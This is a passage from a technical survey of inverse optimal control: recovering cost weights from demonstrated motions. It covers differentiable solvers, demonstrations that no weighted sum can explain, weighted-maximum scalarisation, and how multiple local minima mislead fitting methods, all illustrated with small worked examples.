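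Bravo-Palacios and colleagues run both planning and differentiation on a graphics processor, which can handle many problems at once. They report that their solver is up to 15 times as fast as the best solver for ordinary processors and up to 58 times as fast as earlier differentiable solvers for graphics processors. Several of the earlier differentiable solvers could not handle limits on the state, such as the limit that keeps an elbow from bending backwards. *PANDA* (2026) describes another differentiable solver, which applies the implicit function theorem to a residual that equals zero at the planner's solution, rather than to the KKT conditions. It also avoids storing large matrices.

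Faster planning also helps searches that use no derivatives. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues tuned their planner for a full-size racing car with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of past trials and uses it to choose the next one. The car drove significantly faster than with hand-chosen settings, so when there are few weights, the derivative may not be worth programming. Xu and colleagues also note that solving the planning problem, rather than differentiating it, limits the speed of learning.

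### Planning and fitting at the same time

Early in the search the weights are wrong, so an exact plan for them is mostly wasted effort. The single-level reformulation avoids it. It treats the weights, the trajectory and the multipliers as unknowns of one problem:

minimise ½‖x − x_demo‖² over w, x and λ, subject to the KKT conditions for x under w.

The solver may violate the KKT conditions while it runs but must satisfy them at the end. Inverse KKT instead fixes the trajectory to the recorded one and minimises the violation. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger's treatment of noisy controls, described earlier, has the same form.

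For the hand and the light, the single condition is (1 + θ)x = 2. Suppose the solver starts at θ = 0 and x = 2, and at each step replaces the condition with its straight-line approximation. The first step gives θ = 0.5 and x = 1. The best position for θ = 0.5 is 1.33, so x = 1 is not yet an optimal plan. The second step keeps x = 1 and corrects θ to 1, which is the exact answer.

| Step | Gradient descent (step size 0.25) | Gauss-Newton | Single-level |
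|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.574 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.992 | 1 |

Bečanović and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated two-joint arm reaching from a hanging position to a point in front of the body. Each reach lasted 1.2 seconds and was sampled 120 times. The cost had five features: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque. They added noise to each joint separately, at 11 levels from 0.1 to 10 degrees, and fitted one recording at a time from random starting weights. The single-level method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for a bilevel search.

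The bilevel search used no derivatives in its outer loop, so the factor of 15 doesn't show that the single-level method is faster than a bilevel method that uses the implicit function theorem. Bečanović and colleagues mention that option but prefer theirs because the solver can exploit the many zeros in the equations and avoid explicit matrix inversions.

They found large errors in the weights at only a few noise levels, while the trajectory error grew linearly with the noise. In some cases the weights were wrong but the trajectory was right, which they attribute to features that vary together, such as joint velocity and jerk. The median trajectory error was 2.37 degrees in a run with noise of about 2.5 degrees on one joint and 0.1 on the other. That seems large, because fitting five weights to 120 samples should average out most of the noise. They may have measured the error against the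 noisy recording instead of the true movement. Even so, the method tolerated far more noise than inverse KKT, which failed with only 0.1 degrees of noise on a similar arm.

The test was also fairly easy. The dynamics were linear, three of the five features were convex, and there were no limits on joints or torques. Because the KKT conditions don't guarantee a minimum, the method could return a trajectory that no planner would produce. Bečanović and colleagues did not see this, and they start the solver from a proper plan, which makes it less likely.

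### What limits on the controls do to the gradient

Real muscles and motors have limits, so suppose a stop prevents the hand from going beyond 1.5. The planner then returns the smaller of 2/(1 + θ) and 1.5. For θ below 1/3, the hand rests against the stop and small changes in θ don't change the plan. As θ rises past 1/3, the hand leaves the stop. The plan is continuous at that point, but its slope changes abruptly from 0 to −1.125.

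This behaviour is consistent with Yu and Wang's result on convex problems, described earlier, which allows kinks but not jumps. The plan is a Lipschitz function of the weights, so the controls change by at most M‖S‖/σ times the change in the weights, where M bounds the feature gradients, ‖S‖ measures how strongly the controls affect the state, and σ is the fixed weight on control effort. The proof compares the optimality conditions of two plans without differentiating either plan. In the example with the light, the same reasoning limits the slope without the stop to 4/2 = 2, which is exactly the slope at θ = 0. A smaller σ weakens the guarantee because a lower penalty on control effort does less to limit changes in the controls.

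The flat stretch beside a kink causes more trouble than the kink itself, since a search rarely lands exactly on a kink. At θ = 0 the hand rests against the stop at 1.5 and the recording is 1, so the loss is 0.125, but its gradient is zero. Gradient descent therefore stays at θ = 0, although θ = 1 fits perfectly. A search without derivatives would escape by trying a large enough θ.

Numerical tolerances make the computed slope zero just outside the flat stretch as well. Xu and colleagues treat a limit as active when the plan comes within a small threshold of it. At θ = 0.335 the hand is at 1.498, just free of the stop, and the correct slope of the loss is −0.56. With a threshold of 0.01, the method would count the stop as active and return a slope of zero.

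One remedy is to replace the limit with a barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the hand approaches the stop. Adding −0.1 log(1.5 − x) to the cost moves the plan at θ = 0 to 1.41 and gives the loss a slope of −0.07, which is small but has the correct sign. However, a plan with a barrier can never touch the limit. If the person did touch it and the analyst is also estimating its position, the fit has to place it too far out. In Xu and colleagues' tests, fitting with barriers was stable but ended further from the demonstrations than fitting with the actual limits.

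Limits also complicate the single-level method, because each one adds the condition that either the limit is active or its multiplier is zero, and these either-or conditions violate the regularity assumptions of standard solvers. Yu and Wang relax the conditions by letting the product of the multiplier and the distance to the limit be slightly positive, then shrinking the maximum allowed product towards zero. Their convergence proof assumes that the multipliers stay bounded, and it guarantees a weaker kind of stationarity than the ordinary KKT conditions would.

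They also study a version that combines trajectory distance with excess cost by choosing the trajectory closest to the recording among those whose cost exceeds the minimum by at most ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the global solutions of this version approach global solutions of the bilevel problem, at least along a subsequence. The result assumes that a solver can find the global solutions for each ε, but the problem remains non-convex.

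Yu and Wang's result on noise also doesn't require derivatives. Suppose the noise-free loss near the true weights grows at least as fast as γ times the squared error in the weights. Then any local minimum of the noisy problem close enough to the true weights differs from them by at most a constant times the noise, and the constant is inversely proportional to γ. For the hand and the light without the stop, γ is about 0.125, and a recording error of 0.01 changes θ by about 0.02, well below the theorem's bound of 0.16.

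If the recorded hand rests against the stop, γ is zero. Every θ from 0 to 1/3 then reproduces the recording exactly, and a more accurate camera would not narrow the range.

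## When no weights can explain the demonstration

Some demonstrations are not optimal under any set of weights, even when the person chose sensibly, the recording is perfect and the planner always finds the global minimum. This happens because the cost is a weighted sum, and some good trade-offs do not minimize any weighted sum.

Suppose a walker can get home by three paths and cares only about length and risk.

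| Path | Length | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

The walker takes C, which is a reasonable choice. A is riskier and B is longer, so C is Pareto-optimal. But suppose the weights sum to one, and let w be the weight on length. Then A costs 9 − 8w, B costs 1 + 8w and C always costs 6. C costs no more than A only if w is at most 3/8, and no more than B only if w is at least 5/8, so no w makes C the best choice. For any w, either A or B costs at most 5, so C always costs at least 1 more than the best route.

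### A dent in the front

On a plot with length across and risk upwards, each path is a point, and points with the same weighted cost lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the cost means sliding this line away from the lower-left corner until it first touches a point. It always touches A or B before C, because C lies above the segment joining them. A weighted sum can therefore select only points on the lower-left boundary of the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose. C lies in a dent in the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal totals.

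A and B are therefore supported and C is unsupported. The weighted-sum method, which *ParetoChat* (2026) traces to Zadeh in 1963, can miss points like C whenever the options are discrete. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states as a theorem a convexity condition that rules out such points. The condition fails here because the set of totals, even with every worse point added, contains A and B but not their midpoint, (5, 5). *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) illustrates that a weighted sum finds only the two ends of a front that bulges toward worse totals along its whole length.

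The midpoint also gives a proof that works for any number of features. It is lower than C by 1 on both length and risk, so it costs less than C under any weights. Its cost is the average of the costs of A and B, so at least one of them also costs less than C. With finitely many paths, linear-programming duality shows that a path is optimal for no non-negative weights exactly when some weighted average of the available totals is lower than it on every feature. The best such average is the one whose smallest improvement on any feature is largest, and that improvement equals the path's excess cost under the weights most favourable to it. In the example, both are 1.

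### What a maximum-entropy fit makes of path C

With both weights at zero, the maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third, so the expected length and expected risk are both 5.33. The walker's path has 6 of each, so fitting makes both weights negative. Negative weights favour C, which has the largest combined total, and its probability approaches 1 as both weights go to minus infinity. The fitted model describes someone who seeks length and risk. If the analyst requires non-negative weights, the fit stops at w = 0, where all three paths are equally likely.

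A general theorem explains the divergence. A finite, unique best fit exists if and only if the observed totals lie strictly inside the convex hull of the possible totals. C is a corner of the triangle ABC, so there is no finite fit. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (Fienberg, Rinaldo and Zhou, 2009) uses the same theorem to explain failed fits in social network models, which have the same exponential form.

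Adding a fourth path, D = (9, 9), which is longer and riskier than C, puts C inside the hull, so the fit converges. By symmetry both weights have the same value s, and matching the walker's average features requires 3e^(−18s) = 2e^(−10s), so s = ln(1.5)/8, or about 0.051. The weights are positive and the expected features are exactly 6 and 6, so an analyst who checked only the weights and expected features would see nothing wrong. However, the path probabilities are about 0.28 each for A and B, 0.25 for C and 0.19 for D. The walker takes C every time, but the model assigns it a lower probability than A or B. At 25.3 per cent, that probability is only slightly above the 25 per cent that C would have if the walker chose among the four paths at random.

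The weights also depend heavily on how bad D is. If D were (8, 8), both fitted weights would be zero, and if it were (7, 7), they would be negative again, even though the walker behaves the same way in all three cases. More recordings of C would not help, because they leave the average features unchanged.

### How randomising fills the dent

A walker who tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B has an average length of 5 and an average risk of 5, which beats C on both features. Randomising makes the set of expected totals convex. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves for Markov decision processes that weighted sums then find all the Pareto-optimal policies. The theorem doesn't provide weights that explain C, because C is no longer Pareto-optimal once the coin toss is available.

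A mixture of A and B is optimal only when it ties with both. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of the two cost 5, so a planner may return any of them, and most planners return A or B. Turning A or B into a mixture can take only a very small change to the policy. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a policy that randomises in at most one state can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners of the front. For the walker, this state is the junction where A and B split.

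Abbeel and Ng's feature matching can also return a mixture of policies. Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on whether the person's cost applies to long-run averages or to each trip. Suppose the walker wants to keep the larger of the two totals low. If the cost applies to averages, the coin toss scores 5 and beats C, which scores 6. But on any single trip the coin toss scores 9 whichever way it lands, so C is better if the cost applies to each trip. A courier company that pays for fuel and accidents over thousands of deliveries can mostly judge by averages, but a patient who will have only one operation has to judge by that single outcome.

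*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) treats this as part of specifying the problem, so the user has to state whether stochastic policies are allowed. In its example, a mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with less of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even when it lies in a dent in the Pareto front. The survey concludes that such an owner has a nonlinear cost, whether explicit or implicit. If the owner could alternate between the first two sites and the clients were willing to wait, the mixture might serve just as well.

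### Paths around obstacles

Dents in the Pareto front are common in motion planning. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) planned paths between a fixed start and goal with two obstacles in the way. The robot could squeeze between the obstacles or go around them, and the features were path length and closeness to the obstacles. Weighted sums found only a small subset of the Pareto-optimal paths, and tuning the weights more finely would not have produced the intermediate ones.

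They compared the weighted sum with the weighted maximum, also called Chebyshev scalarisation. This cost is the largest of the weighted features, max(w₁φ₁, …, wₙφₙ), plus a very small multiple of the features' sum to break ties. It has the same number of weights as the weighted sum. With equal weights of 1, paths A, B and D all cost 9 and C costs 6, so the planner picks C.

For each cost, Wilde and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights and recorded the distinct solutions. They also measured, with the features normalised, the largest gap, defined as the greatest distance from any point on the front to the nearest solution found.

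| Problem | Largest gap: sum | Largest gap: maximum | Solutions: sum | Solutions: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 0.49 | 0.15 | 9 | 17 |
| Driving near another car | 0.52 | 0.28 | 22 | 29 |
| Roadmap, summed closeness | 0.26 | 0.19 | 11 | 40 |
| Roadmap, minimum closeness | 0.42 | 0.20 | 6 | 10 |

The maximum does better in every row. The driving result is less clear-cut than the others because the numerical solver sometimes returned suboptimal trajectories, and the researchers had to filter out the dominated ones. The experiments measure what a planner can produce and don't show how often people choose the trade-offs that a weighted sum misses.

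Wilde and colleagues also state that the weighted maximum is strictly more expressive whenever at least one feature is not convex and continuous, which is too strong. Suppose the trajectories are labelled by a number x and the features are √|x| and (1 − √|x|)². The first is not convex, but with y = √|x|, the two become y and (1 − y)², and weighted sums reach every point on that front. Non-convex features are therefore a reason to look for a dent in the front, but they don't prove that one exists. Wilde and colleagues are right that the maximum is never less expressive.

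### Planning and fitting with a maximum

The maximum adds little difficulty in continuous problems. The planner minimises a new variable t plus the small tie-breaking term, subject to wᵢφᵢ ≤ t for every feature. This keeps the problem smooth if the features are smooth.

Planning on graphs is harder because Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, keeps only the lowest-cost way to reach each junction. Suppose one way to a junction has totals (1, 5) and another has (4, 4). Under the equal-weight maximum they cost 5 and 4, so the algorithm discards the first. If the last stretch then adds (5, 0), the discarded route would have totals (6, 5) and cost 6, while the one it kept has totals (9, 4) and costs 9. A correct planner has to keep every partial path that no other dominates, and the number of such paths can grow exponentially. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem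 is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

The typical case is much better. In 1,000 trials on roadmaps with 2,000 vertices, with random endpoints and weights, a planner that kept at most 50 partial paths per vertex found solutions with costs less than 0.1 per cent above the optimum. It took about 250 times as long as Dijkstra's algorithm on average, but still under three seconds. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance cut the factor to below 35. With this estimate, keeping only five partial paths per vertex still gave nearly optimal results and took almost no extra time. NP-hardness is therefore a weak objection for a robot that plans one route at a time, but it matters more when a fitting method has to call the planner thousands of times.

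It is easy to find weights that explain a single demonstration under the weighted maximum. If the demonstration's feature totals are all positive, each weight can be one divided by the total on that feature. The demonstration then costs exactly 1 before the tie-break, and a path could cost less only by being lower on every feature, which is impossible if the demonstration is Pareto-optimal. For C, this gives equal weights, and any weight on length between 0.4 and 0.6 also works. Because the weighted maximum can explain any single Pareto-optimal path, a perfect fit to one path is no evidence that the person uses such a cost. Testing this requires fitting several demonstrations with the same weights.

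The fit also loses the convexity that made the weighted sum attractive. As the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2, the excess cost of C falls from 5 to 4.5 to 3. If the excess cost were convex, it would be at most 4 at a weight of 0.1, the average of its values at 0 and 0.2.

Another drawback of the maximum is that it depends on where each feature's zero is set. Suppose all three paths begin with the same unavoidable stretch of length 10. Their lengths become 11, 19 and 16, and the equal-weight maximum now picks A. Adding the same constant to every path would not change which one a weighted sum picks. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (Kaya and Maurer, 2023) measures each feature from a reference value slightly better than the best achievable one, partly because this spreads the computed points more evenly along the front.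 The choice of reference is a matter of convenience when mapping the front, but when inferring a person's weights it is an assumption about the level from which that person measures each feature.

Wilde and colleagues leave it to future work to learn such weights from people, but a method for two features already existed. In *Inferring Routing Preferences of Bicyclists from Sparse Sets of Trajectories* (2018), Oehrlein, Förster and colleagues describe how Balteanu, Jossé and Schubert fitted a weighted maximum to a traveller's route in 2013. Oehrlein and colleagues accept that the parameter of this maximum can explain how the traveller trades one feature against the other, but they don't use the method because standard routing software can't plan with the result.

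Smoothed versions of the maximum suit learning by gradient descent. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to adapt to any stated preference in a simulated city. They found the smoothed maximum more robust than weighted sums on non-convex fronts, though the policy still struggled where the front was also broken into separate pieces.

### Extra features, limits and shorter pieces

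An analyst can instead keep the weighted sum and add features. Adding a feature can't make a supported path unsupported, because the new feature's weight can be zero. If the analyst adds the squares of total length and total risk, with a weight of 1 on each square and 0 on the original features, A and B cost 82 each, D costs 162, and C costs the least, at 72. Squaring total risk makes each further unit of risk matter more than the last, which is plausible. However, the square of a total is not the sum of the squares along the path, so ordinary route planners can't handle it directly.

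The walker may have chosen C for a feature unrelated to length or risk, such as a river beside the route. Data from one map can't distinguish a walker who dislikes extremes from one who likes rivers, so the analyst needs a second map with a similar dent and no river.

A feature that equals 0 on C and 1 on every other path would also make C optimal, but only by memorising the path, much as the cost (u + Kx)² did for the one-state regulator, and it would be undefined on a new map. A long list of apparently reasonable features or a flexible learned cost can also memorise paths, in a way that is harder to notice. The sensible test is whether weights fitted to some trips predict others.

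The third option is to use a limit, as in "Take the shortest path with risk at most 6." This rule selects C, since A and D exceed the limit and B is longer. Any other limit above 6 and below 9 would also select C, and the demonstration can't narrow this range. A limit also implies that the person would accept no extra risk beyond it, however much shorter the path. That is natural for a legal or physical limit but doubtful for a preference. Wilde and colleagues add that methods of this type depend on how finely the analyst spaces the candidate limits, and may need several planning runs to confirm that a solution is Pareto-optimal.

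All of these explanations fit C perfectly, but they predict different choices when the walker has two new options:

| Explanation of C | (7, 7) or (8, 1) | (2, 7) or (8, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest maximum, equal weights | (7, 7) | (2, 7) |
| Lowest sum of squares | (8, 1) | (2, 7) |
| Shortest path with risk at most 6 | (8, 1) | (8, 6) |

Two well-chosen questions would therefore separate them, and an analyst who can ask the walker should do so before choosing a remedy.

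Transport researchers often cut the route into pieces instead, each of which is optimal for some weighted sum. The cuts may correspond to real stops. Oehrlein and colleagues apply a method to cyclists that uses one set of weights for all the pieces and searches for the smallest number of pieces. For one 51 km mountain-bike ride, the best weights implied that the rider would accept a detour of up to 63 per cent to stay on favoured types of road.

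Cutting a demonstration into pieces has the same weakness as adding features, because a short enough piece is nearly always optimal under some set of weights. With the number of intersections as a feature, the method in *Scalable Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Trajectory Segmentation and Driving Preference Mining* (Barth, Jepsen and colleagues, 2020) can cut any car journey into optimal pieces, except for road segments that loop back to their own start. The useful evidence is the location of the cuts. On journeys that all the compared methods could cut, this method recovered 56 per cent of the known stops, but it made 2.39 cuts for every such stop. Some of the extra cuts marked real events, such as a detour to a petrol station.

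### Recognising an unsupported demonstration

The most direct test is a linear program that finds non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise the demonstration's excess cost, δ. Barth and colleagues solve it without listing every route. As in Ng and Russell's program for recorded behaviour, a planner finds the best route for each new set of weights and adds it to the list. Barth and colleagues stop when no route violates the constraints. For path C, the program needs only A and B and stops at δ = 1.

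Barth and colleagues tested whether any weights could make each of 1,306,392 recorded car journeys in Denmark optimal, using travel time, congestion, crowdedness and the number of intersections as features. They found such weights for 590,251 journeys, or 45 per cent. Trade-offs that linear weights can't represent can't account for all of the other 55 per cent, because drivers also make stops along the way and the estimated travel times contain errors. When the researchers planned new routes with the best weights for each journey, these routes covered 74 per cent of the original on average, compared with 70 per cent for routes that minimised travel time alone.

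Finding the cause of a positive δ takes a second check. If a single available path beats the demonstration on every feature, the demonstration is not Pareto-optimal, so the person made a mistake or cared about something missing from the list. Walking D is an example, since C is both shorter and safer. If no single path dominates the demonstration but an average of several paths beats it on every feature, the demonstration lies in a dent. The constraints that hold exactly at the solution identify the paths to average. This diagnosis requires a planner that finds global minima and a reasonably thorough search for dominating paths.

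Other fitting methods show the failure in their own ways:

- A planner that runs through all the weights jumps from B straight to A and never returns the demonstrated path. The trajectory error therefore has a floor that no search can get below.
- A maximum-entropy model ranks the demonstration below paths that the person never took, or its weights run to zero or below.
- A model that also estimates how closely the person follows the cost reports low confidence for every set of weights.

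*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports the last of these signs with a seven-joint robot arm. The person's demonstration depended on the arm's distance from their body, which was not one of the robot's features, and the estimated confidence was low for all weights. A missing feature caused this, so low confidence alone doesn't identify a dent.

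Inverse KKT may give no sign that no weights can explain the demonstration. Emmerich and Deutz consider a rectangle whose designer wants a large area and a short perimeter. Every square is Pareto-optimal. A square with sides of 2 satisfies the KKT conditions with equal weights on negative area and perimeter, so inverse KKT would return those weights with a residual of zero. But the square is a saddle point of the weighted cost, not a minimum. Its cost is 2, while a square with sides of 6 has a cost of −6, and larger squares have lower costs still. Solving the planning problem once with the fitted weights would expose the error.

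The way an analyst collects the data can also hide a dent. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that learn a user's weights by showing a set of precomputed solutions and asking for feedback. The set is chosen to include a nearly optimal solution for any weights, but every solution in it comes from optimizing a weighted sum. A user who would have preferred C therefore sees only A and B, and a weighted sum will fit whichever of the two the user picks.

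## When the planning problem has several minima

When a jug stands between the hand and the cup, there are two good paths to the cup, one on each side of the jug. Each has a lower cost than any slight variation of it, so a planner that improves its plan in small steps stops at whichever it reaches first. Most of the guarantees described so far assume either that only one such path exists or that the planner always finds the lowest-cost path.

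### One energy with two valleys

Let x be the point at which the hand passes the jug, in decimetres to the right of the jug's centre, with negative values on the left. Suppose the energy of a pass is

E(x; w) = (x² − 1)² + wx.

The first term is zero when the hand passes one decimetre to either side of the centre, and it rises to 1 at x = 0, where the hand would hit the jug. The second term expresses a preference between the sides. Its weight w may have either sign, with positive values favouring the left and negative values the right. The first term's weight is fixed at 1 to set the scale.

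The slope of the energy is 4x³ − 4x + w and its curvature is 12x² − 4. For small w, the energy has a local minimum on each side of a local maximum.

| w | Right-hand minimum | Energy there | dx/dw there | Left-hand minimum | Energy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.01 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | −0.13 | −1.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.684 | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.17 | −1.08 | −0.71 |
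| 1.5 | 0.65 | 1.31 | −0.92 | −1.15 | −1.62 |
| 1.6 | none | – | – | −1.16 | −1.74 |

As w rises through zero, the global minimum jumps from near 1 to near −1. The implicit-gradient formula gives dx/dw = −1/(12x² − 4), which is −1/8 at both ends of the jump. This derivative can't be used to predict the jump, because it depends only on the curvature at the current plan and not on the cost at the other minimum.

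A different failure occurs at w ≈ 1.54. The right-hand valley has been getting shallower, and its minimum now meets the top of the hill at x ≈ 0.577 and both disappear, which is called a fold. The curvature falls to zero there, so the derivative grows without bound. A solver that has been following the right-hand valley then drops to x ≈ −1.15. The growing derivative can serve as a warning, but it comes after the right-hand minimum stopped being the global one, at w = 0.

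No position between −1 and 1 is ever a global minimum, because the right-hand valley is deeper only when w is negative, and its minimum then lies above 1. By symmetry, the left-hand valley is deeper only when w is positive, and its minimum then lies below −1.

### Where several minima come from

Obstacles are an obvious source of multiple minima, but an arm can have several minima even without them. Bečanović and colleagues fix the final hand position of their simulated two-joint arm, but not its final joint angles. Both links are 1 metre long and the goal is about 1.62 metres from the shoulder, so the elbow can finish bent by about 72 degrees in either direction. A reach that ends with one bend can't be gradually changed into a reach that ends with the other while the hand still finishes at the goal, so each kind of reach has its own minimum-cost solution.

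Contact adds more minima. A robot can slide a box by pushing from behind or by pressing on top, but until a finger touches the box, small changes to the finger's path don't move the box. The slope of the cost therefore doesn't show that touching the box would help. A person can cross a room in five steps or six, starting with either foot. Choices like these are one reason to plan from several starting guesses, as Rebula and colleagues did for their simulated walker.

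### How each kind of fit fails

Suppose a camera records the hand passing at x = 0.9. The KKT condition, 4x³ − 4x + w = 0, then gives w = 0.684. But with that weight, passing at x = −1.08 has a cost 1.36 lower, so a global planner would send the hand round the other side. The sign of the fitted weight also implies a preference for the left, even though the person went right. The condition explains only why the hand passed slightly to the left of x = 1, not why it went round that side.

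A recording at x = 0.3 also has zero residual, at w = 1.092. The curvature there is −2.92, so the recording is at a local maximum of the energy. Every position has some weight that makes the residual zero, so a perfect inverse KKT fit to a single recording with this feature list is no evidence that the person was minimising anything.

The excess cost is still convex in w if the planner is global. For the recording at 0.9, it is smallest at w = 0, where it equals 0.036 and the two minima have equal cost. If the planner is local and always starts at x = 1, the computed excess is zero at w = 0.684, which is also the weight that inverse KKT gives. At w = 1.54, the local planner moves to the other minimum and the computed excess jumps from 0.09 to 3.09. A convex function defined for every w can't jump, so convexity is no longer guaranteed when the planner is local.

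An inexact planner can also push the weights in the wrong direction. Suppose the true weight is 0.43 and the person passes at −1.05, the global minimum. The planner starts at x = 1 and returns 0.94, so the margin-style update raises w to increase the cost of the right-hand side. This continues until w reaches 1.54 and the planner returns a point on the left, −1.15. The next update lowers w slightly, the planner returns to the right, and w stays near a value more than three times the true weight. The computed excess cost at the true weight is −0.86, so an analyst who watches for negative values can catch this error. That check doesn't work when the planner and the demonstration are in the same wrong local minimum.

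Fitting the maximum-entropy model requires the average of x over both valleys. For a recording at 0.9, the exact fit gives w = −1.50, a clear preference for the right, because the weight must also make the left-hand valley improbable. A sampler that never crosses the jug's centre leaves out that valley, and the fit becomes −0.50. This restricted problem is still convex, but convexity fails if the sampler covers one valley for some weights and both for others.

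The result of fitting by trajectory distance depends on where the planner starts. If it starts at x = 1, the plan moves smoothly from 1 to 0.9 as w rises, and the fit ends at w = 0.684. If it starts at x = −1, gradient descent lowers w to move the plan towards the recording at 0.9. The plan's derivative with respect to w grows as the plan nears the fold, and at x = −0.6 it is 25 times its value at x = −1. Just below w = −1.54 the left-hand minimum disappears and the planner lands at x = 1.15, which is the closest it can get to 0.9 from that start.

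The gradient can be misleading even when the planner finds the global minimum. As w approaches zero from below, the plan approaches 1 and the loss ½(x − 0.9)² falls towards 0.005. Gradient descent would still increase w, but just above zero the plan jumps to −1 and the loss rises to 1.8.

| Fit to a recording at x = 0.9 | Fitted w | Global minimum under that w |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse KKT | 0.684 | −1.08 |
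| Excess cost, global planner | 0 | 1 and −1 tie |
| Maximum entropy, both valleys | −1.50 | 1.15 |
| Trajectory distance, planner starts at 1 | 0.684 | −1.08 |
| Trajectory distance, planner starts at −1 | just below −1.54 | 1.15 |

### What the hardness results do and do not imply

A bilevel problem can be hard even when the search is over one number, as it is when an analyst tries many values for a single unknown weight. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) studies bilevel problems in which the leader and the follower both have linear costs and constraints. It shows that deciding whether the leader can achieve a given score is NP-complete, even when the leader controls only a single number between 0 and 1. This means that a fast method for deciding it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

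Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in the base-3 digits of that number. Solving the follower's problem extracts the digits and sets n switches from them, so the switches pass through all 2ⁿ combinations as the number goes from 0 to 1. A sweep fine enough to include every combination would take exponentially many steps.

In this construction the leader's number enters the follower's constraints, whereas an unknown weight enters the cost. Sugishita and Carvalho extend the result to pricing, where the leader sets a price that the follower pays. Setting a price is closer to choosing a weight, although the leader aims to earn revenue rather than match a recording. Sugishita and Carvalho also give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a locally optimal choice.

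Nonlinear problems can be worse. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that smooth costs for the leader and the follower can produce almost any loss for the leader to minimise, including losses with many jumps. The loss only has to be lower semicontinuous and finite on a closed set. For polynomial costs, the decision problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which puts it one level above NP. Roughly, even checking a proposed answer is hard, because it requires proving that the follower has no lower-cost option.

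Strong convexity of the follower's problem removes much of this difficulty, as Bolte and colleagues note, but ordinary convexity does not. In the smooth setting, strong convexity makes the best plan unique, and the plan changes smoothly with the weights. The trajectory loss then has no jumps, though it can still have several minima, as the example of the two-coordinate pose showed.

These are all worst-case results. Unless widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong, no fast method works on every problem, but a particular reach may still be easy to fit. With two routes and three weights, for example, an analyst can plan both routes for a grid of weights and keep the weights that fit best. The results also don't cover every inverse problem. Bečanović and colleagues point out that inverse KKT takes polynomial time when the recording has no noise and some weights explain it perfectly.

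### Claiming only local optimality

The easiest remedy is to claim only that the demonstration is a local minimum. After fitting the weights, the analyst starts the planner at the demonstration and checks that it stays nearby. With w = 0.684, a planner that starts at 0.9 stays there. With w = 1.092, a planner that starts at 0.3 may also stay, even though 0.3 is a local maximum, because the slope there is zero. The analyst should therefore also move the start slightly or check the curvature.

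Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, suggest building the curvature check into the fit as an extension, but do not test it. The fit would require the cost to curve upwards in every direction that the constraints permit. This leaves the fit to 0.9 unchanged and moves the fit to 0.3 to the edge of the right-hand valley, at 0.577.

Levine and Koltun's navigation task, described earlier, provides better evidence for the local approach. But weights from a local fit describe only how the person passes the jug on the chosen side, so in a new scene someone still has to specify which side the planner should take.

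Fixing the route class makes the local claim more precise. A route class is a set of trajectories that can change gradually into one another without breaking a constraint, such as all the reaches to the right of the jug. The position x = 0.9 is the best anywhere on the right when w = 0.684. The excess cost within a class is also convex in the weights, because the proof uses only a minimum over a fixed set of trajectories. Demonstrations from different classes can share one set of weights if each is compared with the best plan in its own class.

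A class can still contain more than one minimum. On the right half of the example, the best position jumps from 0.82 to 0 when w passes 1.09, because hitting the jug then has lower energy than going round it. Requiring a clearance of at least 0.58 removes this jump. The energy is convex over that range, so a zero KKT residual again proves that the demonstration is the best in its class.

An analyst can restore the evidence from the choice of side by comparing the demonstration's cost with that of the best plan in every class, not just its own. The largest of these differences is the global excess cost, which is convex as before. This works for one jug, but a path that can pass each of ten obstacles on either side has up to 1,024 classes. For tasks involving contact, the analyst usually picks the class by hand, as Englert and colleagues did when they required the gripper to stay on the door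 handle.

### Global fits through the optimal value

A global fit needs a condition that rules out inferior local minima, and the excess cost provides one. The bilevel problem is equivalent to

minimise ½‖x − x_demo‖² over w and x, subject to E(x; w) − V(w) ≤ 0,

where V(w) is again the lowest achievable cost. For the recording at 0.9, the pair x = 0.9 and w = 0.684 violates the constraint by 1.36. The closest pair that satisfies it is x = 1 and w = 0, provided that the analyst may choose between tied plans. Researchers call this the optimistic convention.

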